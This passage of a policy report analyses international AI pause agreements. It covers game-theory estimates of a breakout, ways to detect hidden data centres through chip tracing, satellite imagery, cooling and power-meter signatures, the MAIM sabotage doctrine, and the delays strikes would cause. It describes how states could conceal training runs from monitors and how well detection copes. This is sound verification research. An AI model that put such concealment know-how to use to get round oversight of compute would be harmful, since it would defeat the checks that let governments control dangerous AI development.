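### Doubts about the model

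The date of 18.9 months depends on numbers that nobody has measured. The catch-up time is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which drew up its proposals in about a week. Gan states that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and chose the cost of monitoring as an illustration too. Depending on whether that cost is doubled or halved, the model produces either no agreement or one that lasts almost the full three years. The finding that the window shrinks as chips accumulate is more robust, because it holds in every version of the model that starts with a window.

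In the game, monitoring can also deter a breakout even if it would not stop most attempts. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters a breakout, discovering one would take 31 months on average, and 68 per cent of attempts would succeed. The countries comply only because a 32 per cent chance of getting caught makes cheating, on average, no better than cooperating. A government that valued control more highly, or thought it could hide better than average, would cheat.

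More monitoring would lower the success rate of breakouts, but the countries in the example can't afford much more. Even if each spent its whole gain from cooperation on monitoring from the first day, 51 per cent would still succeed. Lowering that to 10 per cent would cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain.

The game also assumes much lower risks than Gan's own simulations. With the simulated risks, a race at the start of the pause is 80 per cent likely to end in catastrophe, so a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than race too. The follower would know this, so monitoring could not deter a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the leader's threat to race believable. The agreement can then hold, but only until month 10.4.

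Even with a lower, 28 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the agreement fails almost immediately. The leader would readily resume training, but neither country gains enough from the pause to pay for monitoring at the baseline cost.

The model also assumes that every reported breakout is real, whereas a false alarm could start a race between two countries that had both complied. Even with enough monitoring, both may race if each expects the other to cheat. On the other hand, the game covers only one round, and governments that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by breaking it.

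Finally, overtaking the leader may give the follower only a temporary lead. If the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the follower would pass the leader's frozen models after a year. It would then have no better models to copy, and its own research would run at 13 per cent of the leader's speed. After the pause, the leader would have so many more chips that it could do 18 months of work in 3.6 months, and it would develop the expert-beating AI first, in month 39.6. In this example, a breakout helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, perhaps to attack the leader's computer networks. A follower with as many chips as the leader would not need to do this, because by the same equations it would develop the expert-beating AI in about 20 months, well before the leader was due to resume training.

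## A hidden data centre: whether a breakout could be detected and stopped in time

In Gan's model, monitors have the same chance of discovering a secret project every month. In practice, their chances would depend on what the project was doing, because buying chips, putting up a building and training a model leave different traces. Suppose a state that has agreed to a pause secretly sets up a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Other governments might notice the purchase, the construction, the electricity and cooling, or the people involved. They would then have to stop the project before it finished training a model.

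### Tracing the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips could be missing. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten hidden sites with 100,000 chips each, or a hundred with 10,000.

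Inspectors who started work today would know who owned most of the chips, but not where most of them were. The sites that Epoch AI has located hold only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. Most of the others are probably not hidden, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could check from public sources.

As more chips are made, a site of a given size also holds a smaller share of the total. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold 5 per cent of that supplier's shipments for the quarter.

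Chip smuggling into China is the best available test of whether outsiders notice purchases on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and prosecutors or journalists have publicly identified cases covering nearly 300,000 of them. Two cases account for most of these. US prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Press reports suggest that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has far fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported, and Epoch AI puts the difference at about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, but if they are true, either case involved enough chips for the largest hidden site considered here.

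Purchases like these can also happen quickly. The Supermicro indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, so a state buying at the same pace would have 100,000 in about seven months.

Nobody knows how much chip smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders detect about a quarter of it, within a range of 10 to 80 per cent. This is an informed guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Governments may know more than they publish. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the US government's hold on Supermicro's shipments to one customer and the indictment that made the case public.

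Trade statistics can reveal large diversions without an informant. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would pay for more than 100,000 H100-equivalents at 2025 prices. But Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026, more than eight months after the period it covers, and the comparison does not show which buildings the servers went to.

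Searches for individual shipments find much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million, or about half of one per cent of the value in the Supermicro case. It also found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips in six months of Chinese government records. C4ADS believes the true volume is almost certainly higher.

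### Checking where chips are

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. The register's entries would need to be checked, and at present the published examples of such checks are physical inspections. Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, although Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000. In another case, described by Epoch AI, a broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, and the order's size triggered a compulsory inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI still lists the order among its smuggling cases, which exclude attempts known to have failed.

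Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place would send a chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds would prove the chip was no more than about 1,500 kilometres away. This would identify the country or region of a chip that answered. If a chip stopped answering, inspectors would know something was wrong but not where the chip had gone.

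Tracking works best for chips that have not yet been made. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. If that worked, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, but a state that planned to cheat would presumably have set chips aside before then.

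### Construction, cooling and electricity

A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above this size. They rely on a test in which software for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. This was a single study, and because it used public images, intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

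Cooling is the main clue to a hidden data centre. A data centre with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres but has to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers is therefore unusual enough to investigate. Smaller data centres look much more like ordinary commercial buildings.

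These findings apply to sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that outsiders could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

Electricity use is a weaker clue, because although a supplier can easily see a constant load of 10 megawatts, many other customers have one. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above that size at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and probably missed some. In the United States alone, officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, whose maximum power use averages 75 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. Foreign inspectors would also need the electricity company's records, whereas they can photograph a site from space without anyone's permission.

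The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what analysts look for in the photographs: a large hall with a flat, pale roof, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and fans on the cooling equipment. A building of similar size with only lorries around it is probably a warehouse. In case studies of Colossus and a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the images did not always match what the companies had announced. The federation agrees with sceptics that photographs cannot show how many chips a building contains or of what type, but argues that analysts can still date the construction and roughly estimate a site's capacity.

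A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, in the same size range as the hypothetical data centre, shows how this works. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates each stage from satellite images, official announcements and estimates of when chips were available.

| Date | What Epoch AI concluded | H100-equivalents running |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Workers began to clear the land | 0 |
| February 2025 | The first building was structurally complete | 0 |
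| June 2025 | The first building was running | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | A second building was running | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | A third building was running | 81,000 |

Epoch AI judged that buildings were in use mainly by spotting coloured blurs in the images, which meant that the cooling fans were turning. Its analysts had an easier job than inspectors searching for a secret site, because work at Horinger began with an official ceremony. The case shows that outsiders can follow a known site fairly closely, but it doesn't show that they would find an unknown one. Capacity nearly doubled in the three months between the last two rows, so a site can change a lot between photographs.

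Horinger's computing equipment uses about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The power per H100-equivalent is this high because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's. A state that relied on Huawei's chips would need about twice as much electricity and cooling as Koopmanschap and Barten assume. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would use 21 megawatts, well above the size at which satellites reliably find such sites.

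Other governments would have 20 months to find a hidden site before any training began if the site took as long to build as Horinger's first building, but four months if the builders were as fast as xAI was in Memphis.

### Staff and informants

A data centre also needs electricians, technicians and guards, and the training run needs researchers. Any of them might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten expect human sources to be less useful for detecting smaller sites, which employ fewer people and attract less attention. This is more convincing for the building's staff than for the researchers. A team training a model on 10,000 chips has to solve many of the same problems as one using 100,000, so it may not be much smaller. Its members may also be well known in their field, and former colleagues could notice that they had stopped publishing.

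Nuclear history suggests that such sources can work. An Iranian opposition group revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western intelligence agencies discovered the one at Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009. But the plants that outsiders have exposed are little help in estimating how many they missed, and there is no published figure for how long an informant would typically take to come forward.

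Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of an agreement do. As better methods reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, the sites that inspectors have to find get smaller and more numerous. Inspectors at a monitored site avoid this problem because they already know where the chips are.

Breakout time also depends on where the limit on training is set. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass the lowest limit in three days and the highest in eight years. A high limit would therefore leave only larger, more visible sites to worry about, provided that models trained just below it were safe.

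### Switching declared chips to training

A state might instead break out at a declared site, by training a model on chips approved for running models. Inspectors would know the site's location but would have to find out how the chips were being used. Monthly visits, as for plutonium, could miss a training run that lasted only days, so inspectors would need continuous measurements.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could provide them. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, repeating the cycle about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Chips that serve customers handle a constantly changing mixture of requests, so their power use has no such regular pattern.

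The beat of a real training run drifts as chips warm up or parts slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency doesn't work. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. The meter needs only two readings a second, and inspectors could fit it to existing data centres.

The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, so they tested the method on simulated ones. When the operator did not try to hide, five minutes of readings were enough to recognise at least 96 per cent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. They then simulated eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective one concealed up to 73 per cent of the five-minute readings, but a whole day of meter readings was still enough to detect at least 87 per cent of the runs that used it.

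Hiding would also take more computation. In small training experiments, the most effective method needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much to reach the same result. If the same held for large runs, the 145-day run would take nine to 17 months, giving inspectors much more time to catch it.

For the test that lasts a day, Kimpson and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 0.1 per cent, so inspectors who tested 1,000 sites every day would get about one false alarm a day. They could cope with that if an alarm led to a visit, but not if it led automatically to sabotage. Power readings alone are not conclusive, because other work can produce a similar regular pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) also found, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, that power readings only weakly constrain how much computation a site has done.

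Stopping a run at a declared site should be easier than stopping one at a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that whoever controls the electricity supply could shut down every chip in a building at once. This helps only while inspectors control the supply. If the state expelled them and kept the power on, other governments would know about the breakout immediately but would have to stop it from outside.

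### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the others through AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, however, a state would disable a rival's project before it succeeded, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack as nuclear states do.

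The responses would escalate from spying and covert sabotage to cyberattacks on data centres and finally to military strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, so that a rival would understand minor sabotage as a warning. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people, and using inspections to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services. Unlike Plan A's mutual destruction of data centres, MAIM does not require rivals to build within each other's reach.

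A basic version of MAIM would not need a treaty, because states already spy on one another and prepare cyberattacks. It could therefore apply to a state that had never joined an agreement. If there were an agreement, the threat of sabotage could help enforce it.

### Whether rivals could see enough

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could not follow a rival's progress well enough for MAIM to be stable. They would mostly watch chips and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter as much as more chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, though US agencies had been watching Chinese AI for years. Agencies would also have to watch many developers at many sites, and a breakthrough might come too suddenly for them to identify it in time.

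Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI programme could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages its data centres, although China was only preparing a national cloud service. In another, American agencies miss a powerful new model design, and China develops superintelligence first. Even good intelligence could cause trouble, because a spy with enough access to measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so the rival might not believe that the spying was purely defensive.

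MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly argues that the "red lines" that would trigger sabotage are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage probably could not stop a determined rival.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree with these critics that poor visibility could lead to an attack by mistake. But they argue that it would make any race towards superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would reduce the danger through inspections and agreed warnings. They name AI research carried out by AI systems without human help as a red line. One critic suggested that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections give months to years, which would leave time to act.

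Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that red lines have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja note that no rival has seemed interested in testing where the threshold lies.

Their reply shows that abandoning MAIM would not solve the problem of visibility, but it does little to help a government decide whether a particular building contains a dangerous project. Satellite images can show cooling towers but not whether a model is close to improving itself, so the decision would be easier under an agreement that banned undeclared data centres. Other governments would then only have to show that a large hidden site existed.

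Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The attackers knew where the main plants were, but inspectors lost track of the uranium after the strikes. Sabotaging an AI project could similarly delay it but make its next stage harder to monitor.

### How long strikes would delay a programme

A 2026 model estimates how long military strikes would delay superintelligence in the United States and China. It projects the growth of both countries' computing and the improvement of AI methods, then removes part of the computing and recalculates when each country would reach superintelligence.

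| What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 per cent of existing chips | Little delay, because new chips soon replace them |
| Factories that make and package advanced chips | Up to nearly ten times as much delay, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Both | Similar maximum delay, which lasts for attacks made later in development |
| Both, then 90 per cent of new chips as they come online | The longest delay |

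Overall, the model suggests a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years. An attacker would gain most by striking early, when it would have the least evidence that the rival was close to anything dangerous.

The country under attack could recover much of the lost time by giving 90 per cent of its surviving chips to its leading developer. In the model, this almost cancels the delay from an attack on both data centres and factories. After a smaller attack, the developer might have more chips than before. A blockade of Taiwan, for example, could alarm the American government into concentrating its chips this way.

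The model assumes that the country keeps building data centres as fast as it had planned. Investors might well refuse to pay for buildings that an enemy could bomb, in which case the estimated delay is too short. The model also assumes that the strikes succeed, which would mean hitting several dozen heavily defended sites in a country with nuclear weapons. If some strikes failed, the estimated delay would be too long.

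If a single hidden site held all the chips that a state could use for training, one strike would set the project back by the time needed to replace them. Buying 100,000 chips at the pace alleged in the Supermicro case would take seven months, and installing them as fast as xAI did would take another four. Striking one site would be militarily simpler than attacking a whole national programme. But the attacker would have to know where the site was, and be confident enough to bomb it despite the risk that it was only a cryptocurrency mine.

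### Comparing the times

If other governments need 60 days to confirm that a site is training a forbidden model, agree on a response and carry it out, the response window is the training time minus 60 days. Sixty days is the longer of the two delays that Gan considers. The table uses the training times from the worked estimate, at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Size of training run | Training time with 10,000 chips | Response window | Training time with 100,000 chips | Response window |
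|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | None | 7 hours | None |
| GPT-4 | 61 days | 1 day | 6 days | None |
| GPT-5 | 6 months | 4 months | 19 days | None |
| Grok 4 | 4 years | Nearly 4 years | 145 days | 85 days |

With 100,000 chips, only the largest run leaves any time to detect it after training begins. A faster response would help with medium-sized runs. The inspection procedure in MIRI's draft takes about six days, so a meter that detected a GPT-5-sized run at a declared site within a day would leave 12 days to stop it. A run of 10^24 FLOP would finish in less than the day that the meter needs.

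Governments have a better chance of stopping a project at a hidden site if they discover it before training begins. A state that took four months to install 100,000 chips and 19 days to train a GPT-5-sized model would need 141 days in all. With a response time of 60 days, the response window would be 81 days, all of it during construction. If the state built on empty land as slowly as Huawei did at Horinger, the window would be more than a year and a half.

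Evidence from trade figures could still arrive too late to stop the training. If the state installed the chips in four months and then trained a model for 145 days, it would finish almost nine months after taking delivery. Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade figures took nearly that long to appear. A customs service that made such comparisons every month could give much earlier warning, though someone would still have to find the data centre.

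The times would be shorter for a state that began with an open-weight model. Ten thousand chips could complete 10^25 FLOP of post-training in about four months at 10 per cent utilisation, and 100,000 could do it in 12 days. A strike after that would destroy the chips but not any copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

Better methods would also shorten every training time in the table. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a site with 10,000 chips could match Grok 4 in 16 months if it started a year from now, and in just over five months if it started two years from now. A site of that size is at the lower limit of what satellites reliably find, but in two years it would be almost as fast as a site ten times larger is today.
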